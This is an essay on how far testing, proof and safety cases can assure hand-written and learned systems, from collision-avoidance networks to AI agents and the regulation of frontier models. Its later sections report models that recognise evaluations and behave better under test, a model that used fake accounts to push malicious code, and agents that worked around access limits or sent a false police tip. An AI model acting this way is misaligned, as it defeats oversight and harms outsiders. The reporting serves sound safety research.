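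Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from six real programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But later bugs are rarer and so take longer to find. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

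Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. A system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which read ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers need time to decide whether each answer is right.

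Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by a different method. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is only 50%. An observer who needs a 50% chance that the program will survive a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must already believe almost all of that claim before testing begins.

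Large hand-written systems contain faults that testing would be unlikely to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some of these systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now let engineers run very extensive tests on simulated hardware. But the simulation may not be faithful, and the program that checks the results may be wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for the equivalent system at Sizewell B 20 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini deny that there is a fixed numerical limit to the reliability engineers can demonstrate,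 because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### What fills the gap for written code

Engineers certify hand-written software with more than tests. They also review the code, trace it to requirements (as DO-178C demands for aircraft), and sometimes prove mathematically that it has a certain property. The question for learned behaviour is how much evidence these methods can provide, and whether anything can replace them.

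A good development process is weaker evidence of reliability than its reputation suggests. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its past projects, and nobody knows anything else about it. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance is only 11/12, or about 92%. In 2011 they were astonished that users of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, still had no agreement on what reliability to infer when a system's developers had followed the recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

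Unlike testing, review and proof give a reason to think that a program has no faults at all. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. The factory press's program has one rule, which is to cut the power if something breaks a beam of light. An inspector who reads that rule may be 99% sure that it is correct. If it is, the program will never fail to carry it out, however long it runs, though the sensor or the wiring might still fail.

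Proof can raise that confidence further, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini warned that people and software make mistakes in proofs, and that a proof concerns a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product. They thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none where it already did. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

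### How far learned models have substitutes

An engineer cannot review a network's weights one by one, but some networks are small enough to check in other ways. In the presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, separates networks that read a few numbers from sensors from those that interpret pictures. For the first kind, developers could use proof, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing to argue that the network does nothing unintended. Cofer suggests that such evidence, together with careful control of the data, might support even the most critical aircraft functions. He does not think complex vision networks can yet meet the same objectives.

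The difference is mostly in the number of possible inputs. A network with three inputs, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, has a billion possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. The number of possible greyscale pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

For vision systems, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes treating the network as a black box and measuring how often it fails. Its example is a system that finds a runway in camera images so that an aircraft can land. A separate team keeps a set of test images that the developers never see, with each condition weighted by how often it will occur in service. The network must be frozen, and conventional software checks its output. The paper also proposes using simulation to focus tests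 where failures are likely, after comparing the simulator with real flights.

In their illustrative analysis, the system is allowed to fail to detect the runway on one approach in 10,000. By the earlier calculation, a developer could support that claim with about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, which is expensive but possible. A function with a limit of one failure in a billion would need about 3 billion. Statistical testing can therefore replace code review when a failure would be moderately serious, but not when it would be catastrophic. This partly supports the ceiling aviation regulators have placed on learned components, at least for vision.

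### A decision table that nobody wrote

Engineers have built ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, both as computed tables and as neural networks, so it is a good test of whether these difficulties depend on where a system's behaviour comes from. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. The drone version, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns.

To produce the tables, engineers set a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for unnecessary alerts, and an algorithm calculated the best action in each situation. The algorithm did not learn from examples, so the tables are arguably not learned in the usual sense, but nobody chose their individual entries either.

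*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table of scores used to choose turns for drones. The table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed entries where the scores changed little between neighbouring situations, which left about 600 million numbers and just over 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could handle perhaps 120 megabytes, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores in only 2.4 megabytes. The network's choice of action differed from the table's in about 2% of the listed situations.

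The network was not obviously less safe than the table it copied. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred at a rate of about 1.5 per 10,000 with the table and 1.3 per 10,000 with the network. Julian and colleagues attribute such improvements to the network's smoother transitions between the situations listed in the table. The single network was too slow, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones. The first set did worse than an updated table, but after further changes to the training the two were almost level, at 1.45 and 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

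Researchers who tried to verify the airliner collision-avoidance table met obstacles that people usually associate with neural networks. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) calls the usual practice of testing each path through a program "hopelessly insufficient" here, because the crucial decisions come from numbers in the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) considers a direct proof infeasible, since it would involve half a trillion cases or more.

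Both teams instead proved which manoeuvres are safe in a simplified model of flight. Jeannin and colleagues then checked the table's advice against these results at 648.6 billion points. With pilots reacting after three seconds, the advice at about 2.3% of the points was not provably safe even though a better option existed. Many of these may be false alarms, because in the model both aircraft flew straight and the system never corrected its first advice. But some were real weaknesses. In one case, advice not to climb put the aircraft on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later, and the developers began improving how the system estimated timing.

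### What verifiers found in the networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving statements about neural networks and applies it to the 45 networks that replaced the drone table. Each unit in these networks passes on its input if the input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Once it is known which units output zero, the rest of the proof is fairly simple algebra. But each network has 300 units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero units.

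Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated requirement. It temporarily allows inconsistencies in some units, tries to repair them, and considers a unit's two cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. If the search rules out every case, no input in the specified range breaks the requirement, including inputs between those a tester might have tried.

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, including these six.

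| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching** | 42 | Holds for all |
| **Advise a strong right turn if it is near and approaching from the left** | 1 | Holds |
| **Give "clear of conflict" a good enough score if it is distant and much slower** | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| **Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option in a similar situation** | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
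| **Never advise a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height** | 1 | No answer |
| **After a weak left turn, continue it or report "clear of conflict" if they are far apart in height** | 1 | Fails |

The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining failure was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining. The proofs could also be wrong, because Reluplex rounds numbers to save time and its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

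Marabou, its successor, can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a trial on 180 questions about the same family of networks, and Marabou reported that the requirement held in 113 of them. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) notes that the certificates do not yet work with all of the tool's features. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used to process images.

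These tools can find dangerous behaviour as well as prove its absence. Cofer describes using Marabou on a different collision-avoidance network, made by Boeing. The network always turned the aircraft away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

A network can satisfy every requirement for individual pieces of advice and still lead to a collision, because the advice changes as the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether two aircraft that started far apart could reach one. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line.

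Bak and Tran's program usually found a near-collision within a minute. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its way when the network's advice turned it back into danger. Random testing would seldom have found such cases. When the two aircraft stayed at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When their heights differed at the start, most batches of 1.5 million produced none. Bak and Tran did not report running the same encounters with the original table, so the compression may not have caused these faults.

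They also proved safety, but only for a modified system and a narrow range of speeds. They rounded the position, heading and speed of the aircraft before giving them to the networks, so only a limited number of inputs could occur. They observe that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no near-collision.

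The ACAS X work is strong evidence that whether a system's behaviour was learned is a poor guide to how well engineers can verify it. The airliner table was hard to verify by direct proof although it involved no neural network, while researchers proved useful facts about trained networks with 300 units each. Proof was possible because both kinds of system take only a few numbers as input and have a goal that people can state precisely, which is to keep aircraft apart. Many learned systems lack these properties.

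### When the same question gets different answers

Variation between runs is a separate problem. A frozen network can be deterministic, but users of language models often get different answers to the same question, partly by design. The model scores each possible next word, or piece of a word, and operators often set the software to pick at random among the likely ones. With the "temperature" set to zero, the software always picks the one with the highest score, so the answers should be identical.

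In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

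The cause was the order in which the numbers were added. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software may add the numbers in a different order when the size of the group changes. The differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two words with almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer then changes too. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

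He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the group. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

The repair did not change the model's learned parameters. The variation came from hand-written server code, much as the mismatched camera frames in the demonstration brake assistant came from the timing of hand-written components. A regulator can therefore require repeatable answers from either kind of system. Repeatability helps investigators reproduce mistakes. Without it, one correct answer does not even show that the system will answer the same question correctly next time.

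A model's answers may be repeatable but still wrong, and a slight change in the question may expose this. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how badly it may do.

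The fall under the stricter rule means that the models sometimes answered a question correctly and then got it, or a very similar one, wrong. If each model had always failed on the same few questions, the rule would have made almost no difference. A server that gave repeatable answers would remove some of the inconsistency, but not the part that comes from rewording a question or altering a picture. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

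The exam cannot be used to estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. It is also too small to support strong claims, since even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 180.

### What is still different about learned systems

Those who want special evidence for learned behaviour can accept all of these comparisons and still object that written code may be free of faults. An inspector can have good reasons to think this of the program in the factory press. Nobody believes it of a network that detects pedestrians, since its own test results include mistakes. Its developer can argue only about how often it fails, and that argument is subject to the limit of 3/*p*. The methods that support claims beyond this limit for written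 code are not available for the network.

Proof does not help much with image recognition. A requirement for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, can refer to distance, angle and speed, but nobody can specify in pixels what counts as a person. Engineers can prove that small changes to one picture will not alter the system's answer, but this does not show that the answer was right or that the system will be right about a different picture.

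The opposing reply is that this difficulty comes from the task itself. Programmers writing a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack a complete definition of a person in pixels, and their program would probably make more mistakes. Large hand-written systems cannot realistically be perfect, as the faults that appeared once in 5,000 years suggest. Learned systems can even be easier to measure, because a developer can run a vision network on a million labelled pictures overnight, while a program that coordinates air traffic may need an elaborate simulation for each trial.

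That reply is largely right about the cause, but it understates how much readable rules help when something goes wrong. If a hand-written detector looked for two legs, a reviewer could see that it would miss someone in a long coat. A trained detector might have the same weakness, but the reviewer would have to guess it or find pictures that reveal it. Training also lets companies build systems for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, so learned components will be disproportionately common where proof and review are weakest.

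When a component has learned its behaviour, an assessor therefore has good reason to ask for the training data, tests on fresh examples, and checks on unfamiliar inputs. The confidence this evidence can provide depends on how many inputs the component has, whether anyone can state what it should do, and how rarely it must fail. Engineers can prove that the ACAS Xu networks meet certain requirements, but they do not know how to write down such requirements for a pedestrian detector, even though both systems are learned.

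## What each line would mean for general-purpose AI and agents

An assessor can at least say what a collision-avoidance or pedestrian-detection system is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single job. The same network may draft letters for one customer and make payments for another. All the leading models are trained, so a line based on the origin of behaviour separates them from ordinary software but does not distinguish among them. It cannot be used to decide whether an agent that moves money needs stricter assurance than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Lawmakers have had to rank learned systems in some other way, and most have started with the amount of computation used in training.

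### Training compute as a legal line

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A network with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

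6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

and falls just below the line. With 120 billion parameters, it would fall just above.

California and New York have set higher thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 more closely.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
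| **Training threshold** | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations |
| **Other criteria** | Capabilities, number of users, tools and others | Heaviest duties only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same revenue limit |
| **Main duties** | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
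| **In effect from** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, but the Act gives them no fixed weight.

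California's law contains elements of all four candidate lines. It covers only models that someone trained, which is a line based on origin. It defines catastrophic risk by harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model. But developers have to consider these provisions only if their models exceed the compute threshold.

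OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adopts the Californian and European definitions. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, but also to some internal uses in which a model might circumvent oversight.

Training compute is easy to check because a developer can add up the operations from its own records before release. But the total is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. It also doesn't reflect how people use the model. A network trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could control thousands of bank accounts and stay below every threshold, while one trained with slightly more compute that only summarised meetings would exceed the EU threshold. A hand-written program has no training compute, so no threshold of this kind can cover it.

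OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on capability. Capability is closer to what matters, but someone has to measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI proposal specifies the pre-emption of other laws much more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors it depends on. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a rival one calling for a testing regime like the FAA's for aircraft.

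### Grading agents by what they do alone

A regulator could instead grade agents by how much they do without people, which is autonomy in its first sense. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to the SAE levels for cars and to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. In its example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent's model and tools stay the same at every level.

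| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports |
| **2** | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| **4** | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action |
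| **5** | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The level of autonomy is a design choice in this scheme. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that it will not exceed that level, and the body would test the agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or environment.

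An agent's autonomy level does not measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues point out that if a Level 4 agent can earn money after one simple approval, it poses much the same risk as a Level 5 agent that can do so unaided. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day unsupervised without harming anyone. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, "agency", for an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on its tools.

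A more important weakness for a regulator is that the framework allows the "user" to be another AI system. A Level 1 agent that takes instructions from a Level 5 agent acts without human involvement, yet its certificate would put it at the bottom of the scale.

The proposed test also does not match the definition well. Testers would run the agent alone, then add increasing help from a user until it reached a set score. An incompetent agent that gave its user no way to intervene would fail when run alone, so it would not be rated Level 5 even though its design meets the definition of that level.

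*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A driverless taxi would rate high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality, because it only drives. These grades distinguish the calculator agent from one that makes payments, but they do not give an overall ranking. If one agent has more autonomy and another more efficacy, the regulator still has to decide which needs stricter assurance, probably by considering what harm each could do.

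In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does next. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on this. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give up control, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people checked before responding.

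Feng and colleagues disagree that powerful models belong only at the higher levels. They would also accept some Level 5 agents in closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues appear most worried about agents that run their own code without preset limits. But read plainly, their top level also includes ordinary coding agents, which routinely write and run programs.

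*Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects such scales but repeats the view that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. Depending on the scale, a ban on fully autonomous agents could therefore cover a common product or, like the British pledge on autonomous weapons, cover nothing at all.

Some scales mix autonomy with other properties. One scale in the compendium goes from a single automated task, to a range of tasks, to all tasks without oversight, so it also measures how many tasks a system can do. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) compares its lowest level to hard-coding a task, so its scale, which is supposed to measure action, also depends on the origin of behaviour.

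### Four systems under four lines

Four hypothetical systems show how far the candidate lines disagree.

- **An invoice script.** A programmer wrote it by hand, and it pays a company's approved invoices every night.
- **A pump program.** An AI model wrote it to control an insulin pump, and a proof-checking program has confirmed that it never exceeds the maximum dose.
- **A drafting tool.** A frozen model drafts replies to insurance claims, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out.
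- **An account agent.** It uses the same frozen model, has access to a person's email and bank accounts, acts without asking, and keeps notes for later tasks.

| System | Origin of behaviour | Action without a human | Harm from failure | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice script** | Exempt | Covered | Moderate: wrong or repeated payments | Fixed until someone edits it |
| **Pump program** | Unclear: readable rules that no person wrote | Covered | Severe: a wrong dose could kill | Fixed until someone updates it |
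| **Drafting tool** | Covered | Exempt | Moderate: a valid claim wrongly refused | Fixed until the provider replaces the model |
| **Account agent** | Covered | Covered | High: lost savings or exposed messages | Changes through its notes and any new tools |

All four lines would single out the account agent. Their results differ most for the pump program, which would face the strictest duties under a line based on harm and the lightest under one based on change. The first two lines would rank the script and the drafting tool in opposite order. A line based on action would exempt the drafting tool even if approval were only nominal.

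Compute thresholds would not settle these disagreements. The drafting tool and the account agent use the same model, so either both depend on a model above a given threshold or neither does. The pump program required no training compute, although the model that wrote it did.

The harm rating depends heavily on the product around the model, even when the model itself stays the same. If the bank lets the agent see balances but not transfer money, the worst financial failure is much less serious. If the bank allows transfers but refuses any above £50, the loss from a single mistake is small, though a hundred mistakes could still cost £5,000.

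### Programs with proofs that no person wrote

People would state in a formal language what the pump program must do. The AI model would write the program and a proof that it meets that statement. A separate proof checker, small enough for experts to examine closely, would confirm that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. The checker would reject an invalid proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

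Engineers could formally verify software before AI, but it took a lot of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the verification of an operating system's core, where the proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Models that write both code and proofs could make the method practical for much more software.

A program can be proved to meet its requirements and still be dangerous. If the only requirement is that the pump never delivers more than 10 units of insulin in an hour, a program that delivers none meets it and could kill the patient. The developers also need requirements for the minimum dose and for what happens when a sensor fails. The program might also do something that no requirement mentions, such as sending the patient's records to a stranger. An inspector who skips the code must therefore read the requirements carefully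 and check whether the compiler and hardware preserve what the proof established.

If the requirements are good, the evidence for the pump program is stronger than the evidence for most hand-written software. But the pump program would count as more doubtful than that software under a line based on whether a person wrote the rules.

The proof covers the finished program, not the model that produced it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, because people have long doubted whether such methods are practical even for more modest software. For the drafting tool, nobody could formally define a fair reply to a claim. But where a task has a precise definition, a developer may be able to use the model once, to write a program, and leave the model out of the product. The assessor then has a fixed, checkable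 program to approve.

### Models that recognise tests

The comparison with certified components is weaker when the model stays in the product. An aircraft part has a defined function, and engineers do not expect it to behave better because it is being tested. An advanced model may lack a defined function, and it may behave better during testing than in use.

In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute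 had expected.

A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's audits suggest that the thought often affects what the model does. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, investigators connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, both recent Anthropic models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

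*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. Adding one sentence to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with shares of 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

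If models do behave better under test, the tests are much weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. 3,000 independent tasks without a failure would normally support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one task in 1,000. But if a model suspected a test in 96% of those tasks and, in the worst case, behaved well only for that reason, only the other 120 would be evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use. Those 120 tasks would support only the claim that it fails on fewer than one task in 40, and even that assumes they resemble ordinary use.

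Volkswagen's engine software also behaved differently under test, but engineers had put that behaviour into the code, where an investigator could find it. With a trained model, researchers have to infer such behaviour from the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, or experiments like peralice's.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

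*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

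Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected that they were being tested. Both explanations would produce the same test scores but very different behaviour in use. A developer who relies on good scores therefore needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

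### When an agent works around a limit

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-access tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

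Testing on live websites is risky, as one case shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

In most of the incidents, Claude could not finish a task within the limits and worked around them instead of stopping. A Korean summary by the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) adds that the cases described in detail came from harmless work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. An assessor who tested an agent only on obviously dangerous tasks might miss such incidents.

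According to PyTorchKR, clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but Anthropic accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A test with perfectly clear instructions would therefore make the agent look safer than it is in use.

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. That protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where a model built for long tasks failed during staff use in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access.

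These incidents also weaken the comparison with aviation. A faulty aircraft part does not try other ways around a conventional monitor, but an agent might. Limits that the agent cannot change are therefore much better evidence than instructions it is supposed to follow. If the bank's own server refuses payments above £50, engineers can test and certify that limit as ordinary software, whatever they think of the model. The comparison with certified components still works for the limit but works poorly for the agent.

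### Safety cases

A safety case could cover both the limit and the agent in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, from evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The format suits both rule-based and learned behaviour, so developers could use it for a factory light barrier or an account agent.

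*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three kinds of safety argument for advanced AI. For the account agent, an inability argument would be that the agent lacks the skill to defraud anyone. A control argument would be that the bank's limits and human checks would prevent serious harm even if the agent tried. An alignment argument would be that the agent would not try to defraud anyone.

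Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, and alignment arguments depend heavily on tests that a model may recognise. A control argument requires the least trust in the model and would work almost as well against a malicious program written by hand, but it becomes weaker if the agent can find a way around the controls.

OpenAI has adopted the idea in part. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity.

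In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and the reviews a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and then to release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outside assessor could repeat that measurement without understanding any of the model's parameters. The 35 seconds do not include the time people or monitors need to notice a problem, which may be much longer.

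Feakins and colleagues, who come from conventional safety engineering, criticize the published work on safety cases for advanced AI. Their main objection is that developers build a model first and then argue from tests that it is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A proper safety case would begin before training, with choices such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retired the model.

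Safety engineers also list hazards first, then argue that the developer has dealt with each one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes it as surprising that the frontier AI argument it examined did not follow this order. Without a list, an assessor can check every claim in the document and still overlook a danger that the developer never considered. In one published example, Feakins and colleagues found test evidence cited directly for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

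The choice of hazards is also disputed. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. If even a negligible chance of human extinction is instead treated as infinitely severe, every advanced model's risk looks infinite and the grade no longer distinguishes between models. British safety law avoids this by requiring developers to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

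A poor safety case may be worse than none if it becomes "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Both would object to a document a company wrote just before a launch.

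Independent reviewers could reduce this danger if they had enough access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it required no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can refuse to certify an aircraft until the manufacturer produces the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims.

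Safety cases let a regulator avoid separating rule-based from learned behaviour, but only after it has decided who must write one. OpenAI's guidelines apply to frontier training, so they would not require a safety case for the invoice script or the pump program. A law that required one for every program would overwhelm assessors with documents about invoice scripts. Whether a system's behaviour is learned would also still affect what its safety case contains. The pump's developer could prove that the dose stays within its limits, while the account agent's developer would have to rely on test results, monitoring records and the bank's refusal to make large payments.
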